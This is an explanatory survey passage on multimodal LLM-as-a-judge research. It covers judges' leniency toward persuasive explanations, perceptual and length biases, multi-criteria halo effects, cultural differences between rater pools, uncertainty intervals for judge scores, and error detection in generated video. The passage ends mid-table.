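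Because the main change is in the threshold, telling judges to be stricter should reverse some of it. The researchers told ten judges to be conservative about accepting answers that came with persuasive arguments. The average CRR rose from 24.4% to 30.4%, still well below the 40.2% these judges had without explanations, and the IRR rose from 11.3% to 14.3%. The formulas give a d′ of about 0.5 with or without the instruction, so it mostly made the judges less lenient and hardly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect also varied widely between judges, with the CRR rising by almost 23 points for Gemma 3-12B and falling by one for InternVL3.5-8B.

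### Failing to see and following the text

The judges answered only 52% of the questions in JUPE's main set correctly on average, and a judge that doesn't know the answer has little basis for rejecting a plausible explanation. The researchers therefore added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves, and they rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given. With persuasive explanations, the only kind tested on this set, they rejected 77%, so some judges must have accepted wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly.

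*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how often judges fail to rank a correct answer about an image above an altered copy. The copy changes visual details, such as an object's colour, number or position, but keeps the reasoning intact. The researchers also asked each judge the question about the image directly. If a judge that made a ranking error also got this question wrong, they attributed the error to failing to see the image correctly. If it answered correctly, they concluded that it had seen the image properly but followed the text of the altered answer.

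| Judge | Failed to see | Saw correctly but followed the text | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

The percentages are shares of all comparisons. Flex-Judge-VL-7B is a small open judge that Ko and colleagues trained on text alone. About 60% of its errors came after it had answered the direct question correctly, so better visual perception alone would not have prevented them.

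General leniency is unlikely to be the main cause, because a judge that raised both scores equally would still rank the answers correctly. Leniency could cause errors when both scores reach the top of the scale, since the study counts ties as errors. The split between the two causes is also approximate, because a judge that guesses the direct question correctly is counted as having seen the image, which inflates the share of errors attributed to the text.

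The judges spotted poor answers more easily when the reasoning was also bad. When Park and colleagues damaged both the visual details and the reasoning, the untrained judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time. When only the visual details were damaged, their accuracy fell by more than 10%. A benchmark whose wrong answers also contain bad reasoning can therefore overstate how well a judge checks images.

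Perception-Judge-Flex-7B is Flex-Judge-VL-7B trained further on about 3,000 sets of three answers: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with errors in both vision and reasoning. The judge had to rank them in that order. It received a reward of 1 for the correct order, 2/3 or 1/3 for partly correct orders, and 0 for the exact reverse. The training method, GRPO, has the model judge the same set several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

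This cut the total error from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors from following the text fell by 6.5 points and errors from failing to see fell by 2.7, so most of the improvement came from the judge making better use of what it could already see. However, the test used the same kind of altered answer as the training, and the gains on ordinary judging were smaller. On the 2024 MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, the trained judge agreed with people on 64.5% of pairs, excluding ties, up from 62.3% before training.

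The reported average correlation between the single scores and human scores also rose, from 0.404 to 0.466. The small judge's 0.466 doesn't seem comparable with GPT-4o's 0.439, which is the simple mean of its results on the benchmark's 14 datasets. The same calculation for the trained judge gives 0.35, up from 0.30 before training.

It is also unclear how much the visual errors in the training data contributed to this agreement with people. In a separate comparison, training on ordinary pairs of better and worse answers raised the reported correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Replacing them with pairs built around visual errors gave 0.458, and ranking all three answers together gave 0.476. Most of the gain therefore came from preference training in general.

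### Short answers, long answers and faulty steps

An explanation also makes an answer longer, and judges may favour long or short answers regardless of their content. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, March 2026) introduced M-JudgeBench to test for this, among other things. It has 3,712 pairs of answers in ten subtasks, with questions from seven existing visual reasoning benchmarks. The judge can't call a tie, so random guessing would score 50%.

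Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, answered each question several times. GPT-4.1 extracted the final answers and compared them with the answer keys. In 1,364 pairs of solutions, one is right, the other is wrong, and both are about the same length. In another 1,610, one answer is much longer than the other, to test the effect of length. In the remaining 738, both solutions reach the right answer, but a model has inserted a faulty step into one of them.

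The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of five judges got right. Chen and colleagues trained the judge in the last column from Qwen3-VL-8B. R1-Reward is an older open model trained specifically for judging, and newer models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

| Subtask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5, reasoning on | Qwen3-VL-8B | R1-Reward | M-Judger-RL-Qwen8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
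| Short solutions, same model | 73.6 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 51.2 | 66.3 |
| Short solutions, different models | 87.2 | 67.7 | 80.8 | 55.6 | 76.4 |
| Long solutions, same model | 70.0 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 51.6 | 66.2 |
| Long solutions, different models | 72.5 | 62.6 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 63.9 |
| Right answer without reasoning, wrong solution with it | 23.3 | 20.6 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 35.6 |
| Right solution short, wrong one long | 61.2 | 47.4 | 65.2 | 44.9 | 73.2 |
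| Right solution long, wrong one short | 74.5 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 62.8 | 51.4 |
| Planted visual error | 99.2 | 96.8 | 90.3 | 79.8 | 91.5 |
| Planted logical error | 97.5 | 97.5 | 95.4 | 79.0 | 95.4 |
| Planted slip, such as a misspelling or wrong digit | 92.5 | 82.1 | 76.6 | 63.1 | 83.7 |
| Overall | 64.8 | 56.6 | 50.8 | 44.5 | 62.9 |

The lowest scores come from pairs in which the right answer has no reasoning, just a line such as "Final Answer: 6", and the wrong one has a full solution. Chen and colleagues used this format only for the hardest questions, those that every answering model had failed. Difficulty alone would leave a judge near 50%, but Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2.7%. When judges can't work out the answer, they seem to choose the response that includes reasoning. The prompt may encourage this a little, because it gives priority to correctness but also asks for sound reasoning with no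 essential steps left out.

This subtask also has a large influence on the overall score, because the published percentages imply that it contains 960 pairs, about a quarter of the benchmark. LLaVA-v1.6, an old model that scores about 50% on most subtasks, gets 35.5% here, apparently because it is nearly guessing. That is enough to beat R1-Reward overall, 45.7% to 44.5%, although R1-Reward does better on eight of the ten subtasks.

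The two subtasks that compare short and long solutions are more informative together, because a high score on one can come largely from a preference for length. GPT-4.1 picked the long solution 79% of the time when that solution was right and 66% of the time when it was wrong. Averaging its accuracy on the two subtasks cancels most of that preference and gives 56%, not far above chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 68%, and GPT-5 with reasoning averages 60%. GPT-5 prefers long solutions, while Qwen3-VL-8B slightly prefers short ones.

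Pairs from two different models are usually easier than pairs from one model, especially when the solutions are short. Chen and colleagues see such pairs as a test of whether a judge can handle different writing styles, but style might also hint at which solution is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only short solutions for the benchmark, and if they were right more often than the other models' solutions, a judge could score higher by preferring its style. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 23 points higher on pairs from different models than on pairs from one model when solutions are short, but only 3 points higher when they are long, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

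Most judges easily found the planted visual and logical errors. The two solutions are nearly identical, so comparing them reveals the altered step, which explains the apparent contradiction with the other studies. The judge may not need the image either. In one published example, about a family tree of an inherited disease, the altered solution changes an affected daughter to a son but later still calls this person female, so a careful reader could find the error from the text alone. High scores on "visual errors" are therefore weak evidence that a judge checks solutions against the image.

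Ordinary training data can strengthen a judge model's preference for shorter answers. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 142,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers. Its score then rose from 76.9% to 97.9% when the right solution was short but fell from 40.3% to 6.5% when it was long, because the model had learned to pick the shorter solution almost every time. Its average across the two cases dropped from 59% to 52%, although its overall score on the benchmark rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.8%.

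To counter this, the researchers used a search method that explores many lines of reasoning for each question and keeps short and long solutions, both right and wrong. They paired these so that length would not indicate which answer was better. A final stage of reinforcement learning on about 13,000 such pairs and some of the ordinary data produced M-Judger-RL-Qwen8B, which scores 12 points higher overall than the original Qwen3-VL-8B. About 70% of the extra correct verdicts come from pairs in which the right answer has no reasoning. The trained judge still picks the wrong answer in almost two thirds of those pairs.

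## Human judgments on several criteria for the same pair of answers

Every pair in M-JudgeBench has one better solution. But in many real comparisons the winner depends on the criterion, because one answer may describe more of the picture while the other contains fewer invented details. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from such pairs. People compared the two answers in each pair separately on several criteria, and a judge has to match each verdict. Human labels are less certain than planted errors, but they cover trade-offs that one planted error can't reproduce. *Multi-Crit* appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, and newer models have since replaced the judges it tested.

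### Choosing and labelling the pairs

The questions come from eight sources. Open-ended tasks include describing a photograph or retelling a comic panel for a blind listener. Verifiable tasks have one right answer and cover mathematics, science, coding and visual puzzles. Eleven models wrote the answers. Some pairs contain answers from two different models. For the others, one model answered five times, and Xiong and colleagues chose the two answers that differed most in content. This gave 3,538 pairs.

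Three filters reduced the pairs to 707. The first removed most pairs whose answers differed greatly in length. The second applied only to verifiable tasks and kept pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong, so that correctness alone could not decide the winner. The third used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge overall quality and removed every pair on which all three agreed. This makes the benchmark harder, but it may be unfair to those three models, because they are also among the 25 judges tested and at least one of them disagreed with the others on every remaining pair.

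The five criteria for open-ended answers are completeness, visual grounding (use of details visible in the image), factuality, expressiveness and clarity. The five for verifiable answers are visual grounding, logic, factuality, reflection (whether the answer considers alternatives) and efficiency. Both lists are fixed, unlike the free-form criteria of some benchmarks for other media.

Nine doctoral students in computer science labelled the answer pairs. Three of them compared each pair, one criterion at a time, and gave a short reason for each choice. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.718 on open-ended tasks and 0.805 on verifiable ones. A label was kept only if all three annotators agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie.

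The final set has 425 pairs of answers and 1,425 labels, or about 3.4 labels per pair out of a possible five. Many of the missing labels are probably ones on which the annotators disagreed, so the benchmark leans toward clearer judgments. The team also favoured pairs with conflicting labels, so conflicts are probably more common than in ordinary use. At least two criteria have different winners in 69% of the open-ended pairs and 87% of the verifiable ones. The most common conflicts are between completeness and factuality, between expressiveness and factuality, and between reflection and efficiency.

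### Three measures and one example

Below, an item is a question with its two answers, and a conflict is a pair of criteria on which people preferred different answers. Pluralistic accuracy (PAcc) measures whether a judge follows all the criteria. Trade-off sensitivity (TOS) measures whether the judge ever prefers different answers on different criteria when it should, and the conflict matching rate (CMR) measures how many conflicts it judges correctly on both criteria.

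PAcc = items with every criterion right / all items

TOS = items where the judge prefers different answers on at least one conflict / items with a conflict

CMR = conflicts with both criteria right / all conflicts

One item asks whether a picture contains more green buses than blue school buses. Both answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both correctly conclude that it does. Answer A counts the two kinds of bus and stops. Answer B also lists a dirt bike, a motorcycle and an aeroplane, with their colours and positions, but it wrongly states that nothing in the picture looks like a school bus. The table compares the human labels with the verdicts of three imaginary judges:

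| | People | One impression | Mostly right | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | B | A | B | A |
| Factuality | A | A | B | B |
| Reflection | B | A | B | A |
| Efficiency | A | A | A | B |
| Ordinary accuracy | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Every criterion right (PAcc) | | No | No | No |
| Any switch on a conflict (TOS) | | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicts matched (CMR) | | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

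Each of the two criteria won by A conflicts with each of the two won by B, which makes four conflicts. A judge that prefers the same answer on every criterion gets half the labels right but matches no conflict. A judge that picks the wrong answer on every criterion still passes on TOS, which only requires the verdicts to differ across criteria.

TOS is the share of conflicting items on which a judge's verdicts are not all the same. A judge that tossed a coin for each criterion would get 75% on items with three criteria and 87.5% on items with four, so a high TOS alone is not evidence of skill. A low TOS means that the judge often gives the same verdict on every criterion, though it could also be doing so because it habitually picks whichever answer comes first.

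### Proprietary, open and specially trained judges

Each judge saw one criterion at a time, with an instruction to ignore the others. Each cell below gives the percentage for open-ended tasks, then for verifiable ones. The last two rows are extra calculations from the benchmark's published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy | PAcc | TOS | CMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 / 80.9 | 32.8 / 53.2 | 64.6 / 83.5 | 43.1 / 65.8 |
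| GPT-5 | 68.5 / 77.4 | 29.8 / 45.2 | 62.6 / 78.9 | 38.5 / 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 / 69.8 | 31.4 / 41.3 | 66.0 / 84.4 | 44.9 / 55.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4 / 69.3 | 31.8 / 36.5 | 64.1 / 83.5 | 42.3 / 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 / 73.1 | 28.8 / 41.3 | 66.5 / 75.9 | 37.9 / 52.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open) | 65.1 / 69.8 | 30.4 / 37.3 | 64.1 / 75.2 | 33.7 / 47.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B (open) | 63.4 / 66.3 | 29.1 / 37.3 | 65.5 / 71.6 | 39.5 / 42.0 |
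| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 54.4 / 55.3 | 9.4 / 16.7 | 36.1 / 66.1 | 17.3 / 25.6 |
| R1-Reward (trained judge) | 55.8 / 54.5 | 17.7 / 19.1 | 45.6 / 62.4 | 20.4 / 24.6 |
| UnifiedReward-7B (trained judge) | 55.2 / 59.5 | 18.1 / 11.9 | 16.5 / 22.0 | 8.4 / 13.2 |
| Coin toss for each criterion | 50 / 50 | 10–15 / 10–15 | about 75 / about 75 | 25 / 25 |
| Best possible single impression | 70–79 / 61–74 | 31.1 / 13.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

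OpenAI's o4-mini was the best judge overall, but it got every criterion right on only a third of the open-ended items and about half of the verifiable ones. Xiong and colleagues conclude that open models lag well behind proprietary ones. The table supports this for verifiable tasks, but the gap is smaller than they suggest on open-ended tasks, where the small open model MiMo-VL-7B matched human judgments on more of the conflicts between criteria than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

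Training models specifically as judges did not reliably help. R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-7B both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and their training data mostly recorded which of two answers people preferred overall. R1-Reward became better at judging visual grounding (from 51.7% to 60.7% on open-ended tasks) but hardly better at matching conflicts between criteria. UnifiedReward became slightly more accurate, but also much more likely to give the same verdict on every criterion, which it did in more than three quarters of the conflicting items.

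A third trained judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, was right on factuality in only 29.8% of open-ended comparisons, far below chance, though it scored 56.9% on completeness. A preference for fuller answers could explain this gap, because the fuller answer in this benchmark often contains more false details.

Qwen3-VL-8B did much better when it wrote out its reasoning first. Its reasoning version matched 37.3% of conflicts on open-ended tasks and 51.3% on verifiable ones, compared with 18.4% and 19.2% for the ordinary version. The 32-billion-parameter model gained much less on verifiable tasks and nothing on open-ended ones. Majority voting over repeated runs raised o4-mini's PAcc by four to five points on both kinds of task, but it didn't consistently help most other judges.

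### Why one overall impression can score well

The last row of the table describes a hypothetical judge that finds the answer with the most wins and picks it on every criterion. It gets every label right on the 93 open-ended items without a conflict and at least one wrong on each of the other 206, so its accuracy is at most (1,000 − 206) / 1,000, or 79%. The number of conflicts implies that its accuracy is at least about 70%, while no real judge in the test scored above 69.7%. Its PAcc on open-ended tasks would be 31.1%, close to o4-mini's 32.8%, even though PAcc looks like a strict measure. Only TOS and CMR, which are both zero for this judge, show that it does not assess the criteria separately.

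On verifiable tasks, a larger share of items have a conflict, so the same judge would get a PAcc of only 13.5%. The 53.2% that o4-mini scored there is therefore much better evidence that it can apply criteria separately.

A judge that relied on a single overall impression would score even higher on data that nobody has selected for conflicts between criteria. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes about 414,000 samples, each with an overall preference and labels on three dimensions. All three labels match the overall preference in 64.3% of samples, and two of the three match in another 26.1%. A judge that knew the overall winner and repeated it for each dimension would get about 85% of the dimension labels right.

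Psychologists have documented this tendency in human raters since 1920 and call it the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch had their general-purpose judges assess one criterion at a time partly to avoid it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of judges of text, also warns that these judges often confuse separate dimensions, such as fluency and relevance.

It is hard to establish whether judges show more halo than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in essay grading as the correlation between scores on different traits that remains after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality. This correlation averaged 0.26 across 12 judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. But for the same human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another, so comparisons across studies mean little.

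Asking about all the criteria in one prompt usually makes verdicts more uniform. When Xiong and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its TOS on open-ended tasks fell from 66.0% to 38.8% and its CMR fell from 44.9% to 26.4%, close to chance. One question asks for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket. The first answer gives one but invents "period attire", while the second spans two decades but invents less. Asked about each criterion separately, o4-mini preferred the first answer on completeness and the second on factuality, as people did. Asked about both at once, it also marked the second answer down on factuality for its two-decade range. GPT-5 was an exception, as its CMR rose from 38.5% to 43.5% with a single prompt. Separate prompts are the safer default, but they multiply the cost and do not suit every model.

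### When the raters disagree

Across nine of the ten criteria in Multi-Crit, the best proprietary judge tended to score higher where annotators agreed more (r = 0.73). Some apparent judge errors may therefore come from doubtful labels.

Many benchmarks combine several people's ratings into one label, which can make an AI judge look better than a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in three sets of ratings of software text and code. Taking the median rating partly cancels out individual quirks, so a judge compared with the median has a steadier target than a person compared with one other person. A fairer test compares each person with the median of the others, and by that standard the best judges from the original studies fell below people overall.

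Selecting the items on which people disagree also gives the judge an illusory advantage over human raters, because the selection guarantees low agreement among the raters but doesn't depend on the judge's ratings. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a held-out human rater, that person showed the same apparent advantage on disputed code summaries as GPT-4-turbo.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends partly on which humans the researchers hired. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared expert and crowd labels on pairs of text answers. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs on which each group was internally unanimous. Three open judges agreed with the crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts.

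### Two pools of raters in VOIR DIRE

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOIR DIRE, a benchmark of images that two groups of raters judge by different standards. It has 626 items, half showing American food, fashion or architecture and half showing mainland Chinese counterparts. An image generator made the pictures with matched lighting and composition. Raters answer a question about each image, such as how good the food looks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Convenience-store food is a typical case, since Americans tend to associate it with low quality, while people in mainland China tend to associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

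Five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored every item. Agreement within each pool was high, with Krippendorff's alpha (read like kappa) at 0.86 for the American raters and 0.74 for the Chinese raters, but the correlation between the two pools' average scores was −0.12. Both pools identified the same items as American or Chinese, so the raters did recognize what they saw.

The negative correlation does not mean the two pools have opposite tastes in everything. On average, the American raters scored the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese images, while the Chinese raters scored the American images 0.85 points lower than the Chinese ones. Within narrower groups of items, the correlation was weakly positive, from 0.04 to 0.39. Lee and colleagues removed candidate items on which the two groups would obviously agree, so the figure describes this collection, not the two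 countries. All ten raters were between 24 and 30 and familiar with both cultures. In a small check with 60 real photographs, the correlation was 0.06, the same as for the matching generated images.

Six judge models then rated the items in April 2026, three from American companies (including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) and three from Chinese companies (including Kimi K2.6). On American images, their scores differed by an average of 0.87 points from the American raters' scores and 1.10 from the Chinese raters'. On Chinese images, the average differences were 1.83 from the American raters' scores and 0.94 from the Chinese raters'. The paper attributes this pattern to two separate failures.

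The judges compressed the scale, rarely giving a 1 or a 2. On the 213 items that the American raters scored at 2 or below, only 10% to 24% of a judge's scores were that low. Compression alone can look like a cultural preference. Suppose the American raters give a meal 2 and the Chinese raters give it 4. A judge that gives almost everything a 4 is two points away from the American raters and agrees exactly with the Chinese raters, even if it has learned nothing about either culture.

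The other failure is defaulting to one pool's norm. To test for it, Lee and colleagues told the judges to answer as a typical American. They measured the result on a scale where −1 is the Chinese raters' average and +1 is the American raters'. On Chinese images, the judges moved from −0.35 to −0.20 on average, and only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint. They conclude that the judges still lean towards the Chinese norm once the compression is corrected.

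The evidence for this second failure is weaker than for the first, because the instruction corrected little of the compression. Even the most effective American persona raised the share of low scores on those 213 items to only 22–27%. On American images, the judges' scores were slightly closer to those of the American raters. In both halves of the benchmark, then, the judges seem to be closer to the more generous group, which is what compression alone would produce. A better test would use Chinese images that the Chinese raters score low and the American raters score high.

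Showing the judges five rated examples, one for each score from 1 to 5, did not help. The share of 1s and 2s on Chinese images stayed at 11–13%, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. Whether American or Chinese raters had scored the examples made almost no difference. The judge's country of origin had an effect of only about 0.1 points, and all six judges scored Chinese images more like the Chinese raters than the American ones.

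Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool separately. Averaging the two pools' scores would turn a 2 and a 4 into a 3, which neither pool gave, and would reward judges that score near the middle of the scale.

### Ordering outputs and scoring them

Compressed scores can still rank outputs correctly. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) examined the difference between ranking and scoring by giving each judge score an interval for how far away the human score might plausibly be. They set the width of the intervals with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the judge's errors on samples with known human scores.

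First, the judge analyses an answer and gives it a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers record the probability that the judge assigned to each of the five digits. They use half of the human-scored samples for calibration. In the simplest version, a small model learns to predict the human score, ŷ, from the five probabilities. The researchers then find q, the error that 90% of the calibration samples do not exceed. A new answer gets the interval:

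[ŷ − q, ŷ + q]

If ŷ is 3.5 and q is 1.2, the interval runs from 2.3 to 4.7. About 90% of such intervals should contain the human score if the new samples resemble the calibration samples. The study's main method instead estimates the likelihood of every possible human score, so its intervals can vary in width from answer to answer.

The 90% is an average over all answers and can hide poor results for some of them. With LLaVA-Critic-7B as the judge, the intervals contained the human score for only 53% of the answers that people scored 1. The judge overrated these answers by 1.7 points on average.

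Kumar and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5,717 answers from the 2024 benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge. The intervals for the human score averaged 3.05, 3.13 and 2.85 points wide, respectively, out of a possible 4 on the 1-to-5 scale, so a typical judge score provided little information about the score a person would have given. When rounded to whole scores, more than two thirds of LLaVA-Critic's intervals covered the entire scale.

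The widths depended strongly on the task. LLaVA-Critic's averaged 2.08 on questions about the aesthetics of images and 3.50 on infographics. To find tasks where a judge orders answers better than it scores them, the study subtracts a measure of how informative the intervals are from the correlation with human scores:

ranking-scoring gap = |r| − (1 − w/4)

Here r is the correlation and w is the average width. For LLaVA-Critic on questions about charts, r is 0.507 and w is 3.08:

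0.507 − (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.28

This was the judge's highest correlation on any of the 14 tasks, yet its intervals covered 77% of the scale. On questions about Wikipedia images, the correlation was only 0.164 but the interval width was 2.38, which gives a gap of −0.24.

Differences in the spread of human scores may explain part of this. If most chart answers are clearly right or clearly wrong, their scores spread out, which tends to raise the correlation but also makes each mistake larger. If nearly all the answers to another task get a 3 or a 4, the intervals can be narrow even when the judge is no help.

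"Can rank" also overstates how well these judges rank. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.507 would mean that the judge ordered only about two thirds of pairs as people did. The paper recommends pairwise comparison where intervals are wide, but it infers this from single scores and does not test it. Pairwise comparison also has its own problems, since FOCUS found that harmless changes made the verdicts unstable.

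Noisy labels probably widen the intervals too. Each answer in this data has a score from one person, so even a perfect judge could not predict it exactly. On Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with scores averaged over several people, LLaVA-Critic's correlation was 0.906 and the average width of its intervals was only 0.68. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to better labels and a more clearly defined task.

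The captions were also easier to judge. LLaVA-Critic matched the human score on 99.6% of the captions that people scored 1, but on at most 64% of those at any other level. Its overall accuracy was 80.9%, so at least 47% of the captions must have had the lowest score. The choice of judge also mattered. Phi-4's intervals on a sample of the same captions had an average width of 3.60, about as wide as on the hardest tasks in the other benchmark.

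## Motion, physics and completeness in generated video

A generated video can be wrong even when every frame looks right. A falling cup may pass through the cup beside it, or an archer may draw a bow and never release the arrow. To find such errors, a judge has to follow the action from one frame to the next, whereas the flat trampoline in FOCUS was visible in a single picture.

However, many judges receive only a sample of still frames from the video, which keeps the input short. *VAR-Q* (2026), a paper about saving memory in video generators, uses a typical set-up. It divides each video into 12 equal parts and gives the judge the middle frame of each. The frames are about 0.42 seconds apart in a 5-second video and 2.5 seconds apart in a 30-second one.

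Whether such a sample includes a brief error is partly luck. Suppose an error lasts d seconds, the frames are g seconds apart, and the error is equally likely to start at any moment. If d is shorter than g, the chance that a frame shows the error is roughly:

chance = d / g

An error lasting 0.1 seconds would have a 24% chance of appearing in the frames sampled from the 5-second video and a 4% chance in those from the 30-second one. One frame may also not be enough to reveal an error, since the judge has to compare two frames to notice that an object has jumped from one place to another.

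A judge can also overlook an error in frames that it did receive. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak distinguished, for text, between a judge that lacks evidence and one that lacks ability. The distinction matters for video because extra frames can only supply missing evidence.

### Human ratings on three dimensions

*FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) introduces FIRM-Video-Bench, which compares judges with people on three dimensions. Instruction following is how fully the video matches the prompt. World coherence covers physics, natural motion and whether objects keep their shape. Perceptual quality covers blur, flicker and similar defects. Experts rated 250 videos from 1 to 5 on each dimension. They watched the whole video, while the judges the team trained saw eight frames, so some disagreements may come from the missing frames.

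The main measure is mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the judge's score and the human score:

MAE = average of |judge's score − human score|

A lower mean absolute error (MAE) means a judge's scores are closer to people's. If a judge gives three videos 4, 2 and 5 and people give them 3, 2 and 2, the differences are 1, 0 and 3, and the MAE is their average, 1.33.

| Judge | Instruction following | World coherence | Perceptual quality | Overall |
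|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 1.66 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.93 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| FIRM-Video-8B, trained from Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Full checklist procedure | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

GPT-5 does worst on world coherence. The human ratings are fairly balanced, with no score making up more than 30.4% of them, so a judge that gave every video a 3 would have an MAE of about 1.2, and 1.6 at most. GPT-5's MAE is higher than that, yet its scores have a rank correlation of 0.49 with the human ones, so it orders the videos correctly to some extent. Scores that are consistently too high or too low would produce both the large error and the positive correlation.

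Zhang and colleagues address this by checking the video before scoring it. For instruction following, a text model breaks the prompt into yes-or-no questions and weights each by importance. A second model answers the questions from the frames, and the score is the weighted share of requirements that the video meets. For world coherence, a model first lists the objects and actions in the video without seeing the prompt, so that it doesn't just list what the prompt asked for. Another model writes questions about each item, and a third looks for violations. For perceptual quality, they use one fixed list of common defects.

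This procedure takes a lot of computation, so the team ran it in advance on 29,348 other videos and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the resulting explanations and scores. The overall error fell from 1.33 to 0.78. This drop measures the effect of training on checklist-based scores, because the trained judge scores videos without writing or answering a checklist. Part of the drop may come from learning how to use the 1-to-5 scale, but that can't explain all of it. The rank correlation for world coherence also rose, from 0.29 to 0.53, and a uniform shift in scores would have left it unchanged.

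The full procedure, which checks before it scores, has an error of 0.73. But Zhang and colleagues don't name the proprietary model that does the checking or report how well it scores without a checklist, so it's unclear how much the checklist itself helps. On MJ-Bench-Video, an older set of human preferences between videos, training raised the judge's overall accuracy from 21.2% to 27.8%, still below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33.1%.

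### Finding when an error happens

A rating of 2 for world coherence doesn't show which moment in the video lowered the score. In *SPOTLIGHT* (2025), Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues therefore had people mark the start and end of each error and describe it. The benchmark has 600 videos from three generators (Veo 3, Seedance and LTX-2) and 1,604 errors of six types. On average, the videos last 6.5 seconds and the errors last 2.5 seconds.

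Suppose an error runs from second 2 to second 4 of a six-second video, and the judge marks the whole video as faulty. Its recall is 100% because it marked all of the error, but its precision is 33% because the error takes up only a third of the marked time. Qwen3-VL often marked whole videos this way, so its recall was high, but it showed little ability to locate errors.

The strictest measure counts a human-marked error as found only if the judge's precision is at least 70% and its description is similar enough, according to GPT-4o-mini. These are the results:

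| Judge | Frames per second | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, in two-second pieces | 4 | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one error type at a time | 2 | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 12.6% |
| People, on 80 of the videos | whole video | 26.8% |

Asking Qwen about one type of error at a time helped it more than doubling the number of frames per second did. However, the measure does not penalize false alarms, and asking six separate questions gives a judge more chances to find a marked error. Qwen reported roughly 4,700 errors this way, about three times as many as the annotators had marked.

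Some of those extra reports may be correct. People working on the same task found only about a quarter of the marked errors, partly because the answer key combines several annotators' observations and no one person lists everything. People found 12.1% of sudden appearances and disappearances, and Gemini found 9.0%. The gap was much wider for unnatural motion, where people found 30.0% of the errors and Gemini found 11.1%.

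The judges' mistakes also affected which generator looked best. The annotators marked the fewest errors in Veo 3's videos (507) and the most in LTX-2's (580). When asked about each error type separately, Qwen reported about 1,800 errors each for Veo 3 and LTX-2, and 1,136 for Seedance.

### Planted errors in 3D scenes

In some systems, a language model first writes a program for a moving 3D scene, and a video generator then turns a plain rendering of the scene into realistic footage. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VideoRSI*, used such programs to plant errors precisely, because the program specifies the position of the camera and every object at each moment.

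Chen and colleagues made 40 faulty programs, ten for each of four kinds of error, and kept the originals. In the first kind, one object passes into another. In the second, an object jumps instantly to a new position. In the third, a moving object hovers with nothing to hold it up. In the fourth, the camera passes through something solid. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, received 6, 12 or 24 frames in order, each with its timestamp. The researchers asked it directly, several times, whether there was an error and took the majority answer.

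They compared the judge with executable checks, which are ordinary code that runs the program and reads the positions of the objects and camera.

| Method | Geometric errors found, out of 30 | Camera collisions found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 6 frames | 4 (13.3%) | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 12 frames | 4 (13.3%) | 6 |
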